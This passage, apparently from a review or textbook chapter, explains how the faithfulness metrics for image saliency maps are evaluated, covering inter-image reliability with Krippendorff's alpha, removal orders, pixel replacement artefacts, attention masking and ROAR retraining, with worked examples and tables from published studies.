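Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for full agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when the images disagree systematically. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* first turns the scores on each image into ranks. If there are no ties, the disagreement between two ranks is proportional to the square of their difference, so a gap of two places counts four times as much as a gap of one.

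Suppose a metric ranks three methods on three images as follows.

| | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The observed disagreement $D_o$ is the average squared difference between a method's ranks on two images, taken over all methods and pairs of images. Grad-CAM's ranks are 1, 2 and 1, so its squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, which sum to 2. The sum is 6 for Integrated Gradients and 2 for gradient saliency. The total is 10 over nine comparisons, so $D_o = 1.11$.

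For the expected disagreement, ignore which method each rank belongs to and compare all nine ranks in the table with each other. The squared differences of the 36 pairs add up to 54, so $D_e = 1.5$ and

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1.11}{1.5} = 0.26$$

This is a low value, yet Grad-CAM comes first on two of the three images and has the best average rank, 1.33 against 2 and 2.67 for the other two methods. With many images, alpha is almost equal to the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from each pair of images, which makes it easier to interpret.

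Alpha has no strict cutoff for reliability. Tomsett and colleagues write that researchers often treat values under 0.65 as unreliable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which uses alpha to check agreement among five judges, gives 0.667 as the usual minimum for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for strong claims.

### The experiment on CIFAR-10

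Tomsett and colleagues trained one convolutional network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and it reached 86% accuracy on the test set. They applied four saliency methods to all 10,000 test images:

- sensitivity analysis, which takes the size of the gradient at each pixel;
- gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value;
- deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that gives only positive values;
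- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP.

Sobel edge detection served as a fifth, uninformative method. The metrics were AOPC in both removal orders and the correlation metric of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. Each metric had two versions, one replacing pixels with the dataset mean and the other with random colours. The table gives alpha for each version.

| Metric | Mean, with edge detection | Random colours, with edge detection | Mean, four methods only | Random colours, four methods only |
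|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| AOPC, LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with single removals | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

No version exceeds 0.48, well below 0.65. Even the 0.48 is partly due to the edge detector, which MoRF consistently ranked low. Without the edge detector, the highest value is 0.37, which is the relevant figure for choosing among real methods.

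Alpha rises for both removal orders as the evaluator removes more pixels, so a score based on the first few removals is especially unreliable for ranking methods on one image. Random colours lower alpha for MoRF. Tomsett and colleagues suggest this may be because the colours add chance variation, but that doesn't explain why they raise alpha for LeRF.

### Opposite rankings from MoRF and LeRF

Averaged over all images, the two removal orders gave opposite rankings. Under MoRF, gradient × input had the best AOPC with mean replacement, and DeepSHAP had the best with random colours. Under LeRF, deep Taylor decomposition and edge detection, which doesn't use the network, did best and gradient × input came last, whichever replacement was used.

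One explanation Tomsett and colleagues offer is that maps resembling edge detection give low values to large areas of uniform colour. Painting such an area with the mean colour destroys little information, so these maps do well when the lowest-ranked pixels are replaced first. They do badly under MoRF, which replaces the highest-ranked pixels first, because painting over the pixels along an edge changes its contrast without removing it. In support of this, edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition had better MoRF scores when pixels were replaced with random colours, which break up edges more thoroughly.

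The second explanation concerns negative saliency, which only gradient × input and DeepSHAP produce. LeRF removes their most negative pixels first. Removing these pixels should raise the class score, because they are supposed to count against the class. But the network already gave 59% of the test images a score above 0.99, so most scores could barely rise. Under LeRF, both methods did worse than random order on the full test set but better than random on the 1,600 images with a score of 0.8 or less.

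This seems convincing, and it means part of the reversal comes from how signed maps are treated. If LeRF had started with the values nearest zero, as Bach and colleagues did in one of their pixel-flipping tests, the two signed methods might well have scored better.

### Scores that depend on the image

Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the metrics with each other across images, separately for each method. The correlation between MoRF and LeRF scores ranges from 0.11 for edge detection to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. Among the four real methods, the lowest is 0.16, for deep Taylor decomposition. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's metric correlates weakly with MoRF, between 0.00 and 0.34. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics don't necessarily measure the same thing.

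The correlation of 0.77 probably doesn't show good agreement, because a high AOPC is good for MoRF and bad for LeRF. If the correlations use raw scores, a positive value means that the images on which DeepSHAP does well by one test are mostly those on which it does badly by the other. This could happen if the class score falls quickly for some images whichever pixels are removed first. The results for frogs fit this explanation. Pictures of frogs had better MoRF scores and worse LeRF scores than other classes, so their class scores fell faster in both orders.

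The same problem affects the inter-method check. For MoRF without edge detection, the scores of different saliency methods had an average correlation of 0.47 to 0.67. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* treats a high correlation as a sign of reliability, since the network is the same for every method. But a metric that mostly measured how fragile each image is would also produce a high correlation, so an AOPC of 0.5 for one map may depend as much on the image as on the map.

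### Choosing a method and trusting one map

Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration that these metrics can be unreliable, and they explicitly make no general claim about the metrics. They tested one small network on one dataset. Alpha also depends on how the network was trained, and Gomez and Mouchère modified the training to raise alpha.

What a low alpha means in practice depends on the decision. Someone choosing a saliency method for a whole project needs to know which one is best on average, and averages can be stable even if single images disagree. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, estimates the reliability of an average over $k$ raters from the reliability of a single one:

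$$\alpha_k = \frac{k\,\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\,\alpha}$$

For the lowest alpha in the table, 0.04, an average over 10,000 images has an estimated reliability of 0.998, so a second set of 10,000 similar images would almost certainly give the same average ranking. Far fewer images are often enough. The next table gives the number needed for a reliability of 0.9.

| Alpha for single images | Images needed |
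|---|---|
| 0.48 | 10 |
| 0.37 | 16 |
| 0.13 | 61 |
| 0.04 | 216 |

These estimates assume that the new images resemble the old ones and that the network stays the same. They suggest that the 100 photographs per network in the IROF paper could be enough or too few, depending on IROF's alpha for those networks, which Rieger and Hansen don't report. At an alpha of 0.04, the 30 mineral grains in Wood and colleagues' study would give a reliability of only 0.56.

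Tomsett and colleagues conclude that global scores do not reliably predict how faithful the methods will be on future images. That is right for a single future image but too pessimistic for the average over many, because their own averages had very narrow confidence intervals.

However, the averages for MoRF and LeRF were very precise, yet they ranked the methods in opposite orders. Averaging over more images evens out the variation between them, but it can't correct a metric that favours the wrong kind of map. A stable average may therefore still be the wrong basis for choosing a method.

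Even a reliable average shows only which method tends to do better, not which is better for the one X-ray a radiologist is looking at. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* counts the images on which DeepSHAP scores better than DeepLIFT, the method it builds on, which takes less computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP had the better score on 60% to 80% of the images for most metrics. If the metrics are right, DeepLIFT would therefore have been the better choice for 20% to 40% of the images, though the better of the two maps could still be a poor one.

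### A benchmark across eight datasets

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* repeats these reliability tests on a much larger scale. It covers 14 saliency methods and eight datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and uses 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. The metrics include deletion, insertion and IROF, each in both removal orders.

Alpha is low for most metrics here too. It tends to be highest on the digits and on small pictures of clothing, but it doesn't fall steadily as the images get larger. Insertion is among the least consistent metrics on almost every dataset. No group of faithfulness metrics is the most consistent on every dataset, so an evaluator can't know in advance which metric will be most reliable.

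Two metrics are clear exceptions, with consistently high values. Max-Sensitivity measures robustness, so its reliability doesn't help establish whether a map is faithful. Impact Coverage adds a patch designed to change the network's answer and checks whether the map marks the patch. Since the patch caused the change, this test comes closer than most to having a known correct result. But according to the study, such patches usually have strong contrasts, so a method that only marks high-contrast areas would also do well. Such a method could outscore other methods on image after image and so produce a high alpha.

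The study also examines test-retest reliability, the agreement between repeated runs of the same test. Tomsett and colleagues left it out because their network and saliency methods give the same result every time, but some metrics involve random choices. Sensitivity-n, for example, removes random sets of pixels and correlates the total saliency of each set with the change in the network's output. Over 100 runs on the same images, chance accounted for a much larger share of the variation in Sensitivity-n than in a version that removes sets of segments. The difference was greatest on large photographs. There are far fewer possible sets of segments than of pixels, so a sample of 100 random sets represents them better.

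The results for one dataset often don't carry over to another. On handwritten digits, most methods beat random maps on nearly every metric, but on pictures of clothing, Grad-CAM and related methods did much worse than several others. DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on ImageNet, but its advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, and it did worse than DeepLIFT on digits. The results differed less among the three datasets of large photographs.

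Most pairs of metrics correlate weakly. Deletion and IROF agree better on small images, where a segment contains only a few pixels. Different versions of the same metric usually agree much better. On ImageNet, their correlations range from 0.54 to 0.92 when the versions differ only in what replaces the removed pixels.

The MoRF and LeRF versions of a metric have strong negative correlations, so the study concludes that they are largely redundant and that evaluators can save time by computing only one. This advice is risky because the correlations compare images within one method, whereas an evaluator wants to compare methods. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the MoRF and LeRF scores for DeepSHAP were strongly correlated across images, yet the two versions ranked the methods in opposite ways, which an evaluator who computed only one would have missed.

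### Does IROF agree with pixel flipping?

Saliency methods estimate different quantities, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. Disagreement between faithfulness metrics is harder to justify. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 17 saliency methods using 20 metrics, including IROF. Their image tests used ImageNet, retina scans and aerial photographs, with two convolutional networks and a transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the parts of an image against each other. Three of the saliency methods build their maps from these attention weights and work only on the transformer. The table shows how some of the methods ranked after Klein and colleagues combined the results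 across datasets and networks.

| Saliency method | Place by IROF | Place by pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM | 1 to 3 | 11 to 13 |
| Occlusion | 5 | 16 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 10 | 2 |
| The three attention methods | 15 to 17 | 1, 3 and 8 |

The rank correlation between the two metrics across all 17 methods, calculated from the published rankings, is about −0.3. With so few methods, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but the value rules out anything close to agreement. The top three methods by IROF are in the lower half by pixel flipping, and the top method by pixel flipping is second to last by IROF.

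The use of segments may not explain all of this disagreement. Klein and colleagues also filled the removed pixels differently, with black for pixel flipping and the mean for IROF, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods by deletion and insertion is highly sensitive to this choice. Whatever the cause, a paper that reported only one of the two metrics could have reached the opposite conclusion about Grad-CAM with the other.

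Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics agree more than chance would predict. For each saliency method, they counted how often its ranks varied significantly less across the metrics than random ranks would. This happened in only about 27% of cases for Occlusion, Score-CAM, DeepLIFT and gradient × input, compared with about 10% expected by chance. It happened in a large majority of cases for DeepSHAP, Kernel SHAP and Expected Gradients, an averaged variant of Integrated Gradients. For Kernel SHAP, the agreement is mostly on low ranks, since it came 13th or lower on nine of the 11 faithfulness metrics for images. The metrics may therefore be able to identify a bad method even if they can't rank the good ones.

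In Klein and colleagues' study, unlike in the benchmark with eight datasets, rankings usually carried over from one dataset to another. The two results can be reconciled, because Klein and colleagues limit their claim to data of similar size and character, and their three image datasets all contain fairly large pictures. The other study found its sharpest contrasts between such photographs and tiny pictures of digits or clothing. Still, similar data may not be enough, since IROF's ranking changed even between datasets of the same general kind in Klotz and colleagues' work on satellite images.

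### How the comparison affects the agreement

Stassin et al. averaged each metric's scores over 2,000 images before comparing the metrics, which removes most of the variation between single images. They still found no pair of faithfulness metrics that was significantly correlated on every network and dataset they tried. The closest pair, two metrics that both correlate saliency with the fall in class score, had a Kendall correlation on ImageNet of 0.82 for one network and 0.73 for another. Kendall's correlation is the share of method pairs that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.82 means the metrics agree on 91% of pairs. Each comparison used only 12 kinds of map, and the study corrected for making many comparisons, so it could easily have missed moderate agreement.

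Pooling results from different settings can also hide agreement. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a metric that builds a new predictor from the explanations and tests it on fresh data. The paper compares this metric with five established ones, not including IROF. One of the five is infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts the effect of random changes to the input. Its rank correlation with the new metric was 0.12 in one pooled comparison but 0.43 within a single combination of dataset, model and data split. The second figure is more relevant to choosing a method, since that normally involves one model and one dataset, but it is still far too low for one metric to replace the other.

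The highest agreement in these studies is between metrics of complexity, which are computed from the map alone. In Stassin et al.'s experiments, the Kendall correlations between two of them ranged from 0.94 to 1. Klein and colleagues also found almost no disagreement among their three complexity metrics, but they distrust the result because maps from Grad-CAM, its relatives and the attention methods scored as complex, although they look more concentrated and less noisy than most. All three metrics treat each pixel separately, so a compact bright patch of many pixels counts as more complex than a few bright dots scattered over the image.

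## What replaces the removed pixels

A removal metric has to replace the pixels it removes, because a convolutional network can't process an image with a hole in it. The choice of replacement can determine the result, as it did when Rieger and Hansen filled IROF's segments with black instead of the mean colour.

### Two reasons for a falling score

Suppose an evaluator blacks out the junco's head and the class score falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The network may have lost evidence that it relied on. But it may also have received an image unlike any in its training data, an out-of-distribution image, on which its output can be erratic. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, raise this objection against insertion and deletion. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation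 Artifacts in Neural Networks*, write it as a sum:

$$F = F_I + F_A$$

Here $F$ is the total loss of performance, $F_I$ is the part caused by missing information, and $F_A$ is the part caused by artefacts of the removal. A faithfulness metric is supposed to measure $F_I$, but an evaluator can measure only $F$.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, divide the artefact further into the colour of the fill and the shape of the mask. Blacking out a pair of sunglasses removes them but adds a black patch with the same outline.

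The artefact can be large. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. When random squares were missing from a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle. When half of every image was missing, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient squares first. Removing those squares should have made little difference if only the missing information mattered.

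### The common replacements compared

| Replacement | What it removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black | All detail and colour in the region | A dark shape, often with sharp borders |
| Dataset mean | All detail and colour | A greyish shape, usually with weaker borders |
| Mean of each segment | Texture within the segment | A mosaic in which the object may stay recognisable |
| Random colours | All detail and colour | Strong contrasts that differ from run to run |
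| Blur | Fine detail, but not broad shapes and colours | Smooth patches in a sharp picture |
| Minimum intensity of the image | All detail | A dark shape, but in a shade that the image already contains |

Replacing pixels with black can influence the prediction, because some objects are black. Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out the bird in photographs of prairie grouse and found that ResNet-50 often classified the results as "black grouse". The score for "prairie grouse" would then fall partly because the black fill is evidence for another class.

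Replacing removed pixels with the dataset mean works slightly better than replacing them with black. When Balasubramanian and Feizi removed random squares, the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve was 0.240 with the mean colour and 0.181 with black. A higher area is better here because removing random squares should do limited damage. Jain and colleagues tried the mean, one random colour per image and a random colour for every pixel, and report that the results closely resembled those for black.

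Filling each segment with its own mean colour is different from filling it with the dataset mean, although both fills are called "mean". *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared the segment mean with six fixed colours and with random colours, and found that it hid the least information from the network. The effect grew as the segments became smaller, because a small segment is often nearly uniform already. Using this fill with IROF's 300 segments might barely change the image.

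A stronger blur removes more information but creates more artefacts. Brocki and Chung explain that a slight blur does little of either, while a very strong one turns the region into a patch of constant colour. They chose a radius of 14 pixels after requiring that accuracy fall to zero on fully blurred images. Jain and colleagues used a radius of 10 and could still roughly tell what the fully blurred photographs showed. In their tests, blur disturbed ResNet-50 less than plain colours did, though some of the bias remained.

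A small drop in the score under blur is therefore ambiguous. If the network recognises a junco by its dark head and pale belly, blurring the head leaves most of that evidence in place, and the metric will underestimate the head's importance.

### Edges painted in the mean colour

The mean colour has a particular weakness with maps that mark edges. For example, a row of six grey pixels that crosses from bright sky to a dark bird might have the values 200, 200, 200, 50, 50, 50. An edge-like map ranks the third and fourth pixels highest. If the dataset mean is 120, replacing those two pixels gives 200, 200, 120, 120, 50, 50.

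The single step of 150 has become two steps of 80 and 70, but the row still goes from bright to dark at the same place. The fill leaves a thin grey band around the whole bird. A network that recognises birds by their outline may lose very little information, so the map can get a poor deletion score even if the outline was exactly what the network used.

Random colours could turn the same row into 200, 200, 30, 240, 50, 50. The brightness jumps down, up and down again, and the pattern differs in the next row, so the contour is much harder to follow. The edge detector in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment probably benefited from this under MoRF.

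### Where masked birds end up inside the network

Gomez and colleagues looked for out-of-distribution images directly. They took 100 altered images produced while computing DAUC and IAUC for Grad-CAM++ maps of a ResNet-50 on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird photographs. They compared the network's internal representations of these images with those of 500 unmodified test images. Each representation is a long list of numbers, so they used UMAP, an algorithm that places such lists on a flat plot and is designed to keep similar ones close together.

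The unmodified photographs form a cloud. As more pixels are masked, the images move away from the cloud and converge on one point, because every fully masked image is the same black rectangle. They are already well outside the cloud when 40% of the image is masked. Blurred images also leave the cloud but seem to stay closer to it, which Gomez and colleagues suggest is because blurring preserves the coarse content of the picture.

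The plot is good evidence that the network represents heavily masked images differently from normal ones. It can't show how large the difference is, because UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, and the width of a gap on the plot has no fixed meaning. The paper reports no distances in the original space, which also weakens the comparison between blur and black.

There is another problem with using the plot as an argument against DAUC. Every photograph in the cloud shows a bird, so a natural photograph of an empty branch might also land outside it. The movement could therefore come from the missing bird and not from the black pixels. Gomez and colleagues come close to this point when they suggest that the trouble may lie in removing the only object from an image, and that a better metric would always leave an object to recognise.

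The 40% mark also comes late, because on average the class score had already collapsed after the first one or two removals. To tell whether that collapse was an artefact, one would need to know where the images lie at that earlier point.

### Leaving patches out of the computation

Transformers offer a way to remove part of an image without painting anything. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. In every layer, each token gathers information from the others according to attention weights that sum to 1. If $s_{ij}$ is the relevance that token $i$ computes for token $j$, and $V$ is the set of patches still visible, attention masking sets the weights to

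$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in V} e^{s_{ik}}} \ \text{ for } j \in V, \qquad a_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

For example, if a token's attention weights on three patches are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the evaluator hides the first patch, the weights become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The token gets no information from the hidden patch, and the evaluator doesn't fill it with a colour. Jain and colleagues get the same effect by deleting the hidden patches' tokens before the first attention layer.

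In their tests, a small transformer kept most of its original predictions with large parts of the image missing. When a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows similar cases, in which ResNet-50 misclassifies masked images but transformers still classify them correctly with the masked tokens removed.

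Part of this advantage comes from the transformer itself, since Jain and colleagues found that it also handled blacked-out squares better than ResNet-50 did, though not as well as it handled deleted tokens. Attention masking still produces an unusual input, because a network trained on complete images has rarely processed one with half its tokens missing, and the positions of the remaining tokens still reveal the shape of the removed region.

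Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking, a counterpart for convolutional networks. It carries the mask through the network and blanks the hidden area again at every layer. It also fills a narrow strip along the area's border with the average of the visible neighbours, so that the border does not look like an edge. When random squares were removed, the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve was 0.577 with layer masking and 0.181 with black fill.

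### The breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen measured how much the replacement affects comparisons of saliency methods. Their transformer classifies MRI scans of single breasts as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches in steps of 5% and computed the area under the network's confidence curve, so a lower value is better.

The two best methods were Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, weighted by the gradient of the class score. The last column is calculated from the others.

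| Removal by | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | Random minus best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.009 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Minimum intensity | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

When black replaces the removed pixels, the best method is barely distinguishable from a random order, and the confidence intervals overlap. With attention masking, the gap between the best method and a random order is about twenty times as large. The best methods' scores hardly change, but the random baseline does, which shows that black patches sharply reduce the network's confidence wherever they are.

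The scores with black replacement are all close to one third. If the network's output no longer depended on the image, its confidence averaged equally over three classes would be exactly one third. A few black patches therefore seem to have pushed the network close to a fixed output, after which the order of removal hardly mattered.

But "black" in this study is an extreme value. After rescaling the intensities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, Poolpol and colleagues set black to −10 and white to 10, both outside the range of every test image. Replacing pixels with each scan's minimum intensity, which is closer to black in a photograph, produces most of the gap that attention masking does. The study is therefore strong evidence against using values absent from the network's training data, but weaker evidence that every painted replacement fails.

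Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the order of the top methods depends on the replacement. Gradient Attention Rollout leads with black, Grad-CAM leads with white and minimum intensity, and the two tie under attention masking. Over only the first 30% of removals under attention masking, Gradient Attention Rollout leads again, with 0.110 against 0.117. The confidence intervals overlap in all of these comparisons, so the differences may be due to chance, but there is stronger evidence that the methods differ from random order.

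Grad-CAM produces a different map for each class, while plain attention maps are class-agnostic, meaning they are the same for every class. Deletion tracks the score of one class, which favours class-specific maps. For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes.

Under attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random score of 0.512, and Gradient Attention Rollout's from 0.336 to 0.409. Two methods that use only attention weights scored 0.407 and 0.413. Much of the gradient-based methods' advantage may therefore come from using class information. However, the averaged versions also use absolute gradients, whereas the originals keep only positive ones, and that change could also have worsened Grad-CAM's score.

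The test set had only 116 cases, and the network classified 57% of them correctly. Poolpol and colleagues reply that a faithful map should describe a weak network as well as a strong one. That is right in principle, but if the network's confidence on the intact scan is low, it has less room to fall. The paper also reports two different scores (0.412 and 0.445) for GMAR, one of the weaker methods, on what appears to be the same test.

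### The defence of simple replacements

An evaluator can argue for using black or grey because the artefact affects every saliency method equally. If black pixels lower the score by an extra 0.2 whichever map is used, the scores are wrong but the ranking of methods is right, and the ranking is usually what people want.

Brocki and Chung offer some support for this. They measured the area above the accuracy curve for MoRF, $F$, and for LeRF, $U$. They then repeated both with masks that belonged to other images and that they had shifted at random, which gives $F^s$ and $U^s$. These masks know nothing about the image, so both orders should remove equal amounts of information, and any difference between them must come from artefacts. Since the artefact in $U$ can't exceed $U$ itself, it follows that

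$$F_A \le U + F^s - U^s$$

If $F$ were 0.12, $U$ 0.03 and $F^s - U^s$ 0.01, artefacts would account for at most 0.04, and the loss due to missing information would lie between 0.08 and 0.12. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and blur, the margins for artefacts were small enough to rank four gradient-based methods. All four beat a random order, and SmoothGrad came first.

Another defence is that a network's response to a masked image is also part of its behaviour. If adding a few black squares changes the prediction from flatworm to crossword puzzle, the network does depend on their absence, which matters to an engineer whose camera lens might get dirty. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) takes a modest version of this position. It accepts that any choice of perturbation biases the result and treats its faithfulness scores as valid only for the protocol that produced them.

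That is consistent, but the network's response to black squares is a fact about altered images, and a person looking at a heatmap of an unaltered photograph wants to know what drove the score of that photograph.

### When the artefact depends on the mask

The argument from a shared artefact has a more serious flaw. Different maps produce masks of different shapes, and the size of the artefact can depend on the shape. Suppose losing the information in a compact map's top regions lowers the class score by 0.4, while for a grainy map the fall is only 0.3. If the black paint itself lowers the score by a further 0.1 as one compact patch but 0.3 as scattered dots, the total falls are 0.5 and 0.6, and the grainy map ranks higher even though its top regions hold less information.

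Balasubramanian and Feizi observed a reversal of this kind. They removed regions from ImageNet photographs either at random or in the order given by existing saliency maps, and computed the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve. If the maps are good, removing the most salient regions first should give a lower area than random removal.

| Regions and replacement | Random order | Most salient first |
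|---|---|---|
| Squares, black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Squares, mean colour | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Squares, layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |
| SLIC segments, black | 0.347 | 0.200 |
| SLIC segments, mean colour | 0.418 | 0.234 |
| SLIC segments, layer masking | 0.542 | 0.294 |

Removing random squares did more damage than removing the most salient ones when the removed squares were filled with black or grey. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword, while salient squares lie next to each other and form one patch. With layer masking, removing the most salient squares does more damage, as expected. The same is true when SLIC segments are used instead of squares, even if they are filled with black, which is a point in favour of IROF.

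The same effect would give grainy maps an advantage over smooth ones in pixel deletion. It could partly explain why IROF and pixel flipping rate Grad-CAM differently in Klein and colleagues' study.

Other artefacts depend on the saliency method. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Integrated Gradients lowers the score fastest at first and then stalls, even though the removed pixels are filled in by simple inpainting. The review links the early drop to adversarial examples, images in which tiny changes mislead the network, and notes that Occlusion and LRP avoid them. Integrated Gradients may therefore be rewarded for finding pixels to which the network is oversensitive.

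A mask can also reveal what it hides. To test this, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered the labelled object with a mask of exactly its outline, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each to the opposite corner. For sunglasses and obelisks, black and grey masks in the shape of the object reduced ResNet-50's accuracy much less than layer masking did, so the model was using the mask's outline and colour to identify the hidden object. With such a mask, a saliency map that traced the sunglasses perfectly would get a worse deletion score than it should.

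Brocki and Chung's limit does not cover this case. It assumes that a mask borrowed from another image creates artefacts as strong as those from the image's own mask, but the borrowed mask's outline can't reveal the hidden object. It also assumes that artefacts never raise accuracy.

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trace the leak to filling every removed pixel with the same reserved value, which lets anyone reconstruct the mask from the altered image. In their example, a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. If a good map is used to mask the object, the position of the hole still gives the answer, and a network retrained on such images can learn to use it.

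*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) still uses a constant fill, replacing removed pixels with the mean of each colour channel, but it also reports results from ROAD, which estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings.

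## Retraining, imputation and training on masked images

Filling removed pixels with one constant colour causes two problems. The network was not trained on such images, and the outline of the filled area can reveal what was removed. Researchers have tried three remedies, each of which also changes what the score measures: training new networks on the masked images, filling the gaps with more natural values, and training the explained network on masked images before the evaluation.

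### ROAR: training new networks on masked images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, start from the standard machine learning assumption that a network is tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new ResNet-50s trained on images masked in the same way averaged 63.53% accuracy. The remaining pixels still held plenty of information, so most of the original drop came from testing the network on unfamiliar images.

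Their metric, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), tests a saliency method as follows.

1. Train a network on the original images and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of the pixels with the dataset's mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the masked training images and measure its accuracy on the masked test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the accuracies, because each run produces a slightly different network.
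5. Do the same with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed.

In ROAR, a lower accuracy is supposed to indicate a better method. It evaluates the method's maps for the whole dataset together, so it can't score the map of a single image.

The main practical obstacle to ROAR is the amount of computation it requires. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 modified datasets, half of them for a reversed test that keeps the top-ranked pixels, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. Zhang and colleagues ran ROAR only on the small images of CIFAR-10 because of the computation involved, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also uses CIFAR-10. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, but note that its computational demands have limited it to small-scale use.

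### A check on artificial data

To show that retraining helps, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label:

$$x_i = d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,(a_i z + \epsilon), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 16$$

The label depends only on whether the random number $z$ is positive. Only the first four constants $a_i$ are nonzero, so only the first four features contain $z$. The noise $\eta$ enters all 16 features, scaled by the constants $d_i$, and $\epsilon$ is weaker noise.

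They then removed features from a linear model in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking would have scored well on an ordinary removal curve. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones remained, so the ranking correctly scored badly under ROAR.

But the formula suggests that the original model may have used the "uninformative" features. Suppose there are only two features, $x_1 = z/10 + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$. The second feature doesn't predict the label by itself, but the best prediction comes from $x_1 - x_2$, which cancels the noise and depends equally on both features. A linear model with 16 features can use the 12 uninformative ones in the same way. If the original model did, the fall in accuracy without retraining partly reflected its reliance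 on them.

The retrained model did not need those 12 features because the four informative ones contain signal and noise in different proportions, which is enough to cancel the noise. ROAR correctly found the features with information about the label, but the explained model may have used other features too.

### Which methods beat a random order?

Hooker and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird photographs) and Food-101 (pictures of dishes). The table gives accuracy in per cent after they removed 90% of the pixels and retrained the model. A lower value is better.

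| Order of removal | Birdsnap | Food-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nothing removed* | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Sobel edge detection | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Gradient saliency | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 | 10.41 |

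Gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than both a random order and an edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did worse than random at this level of masking. Hooker and colleagues state that the three basic methods did worse than random at every level, but in their full results Guided Backpropagation was slightly better than random on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed, for example 58.47% against 60.11% on Birdsnap.

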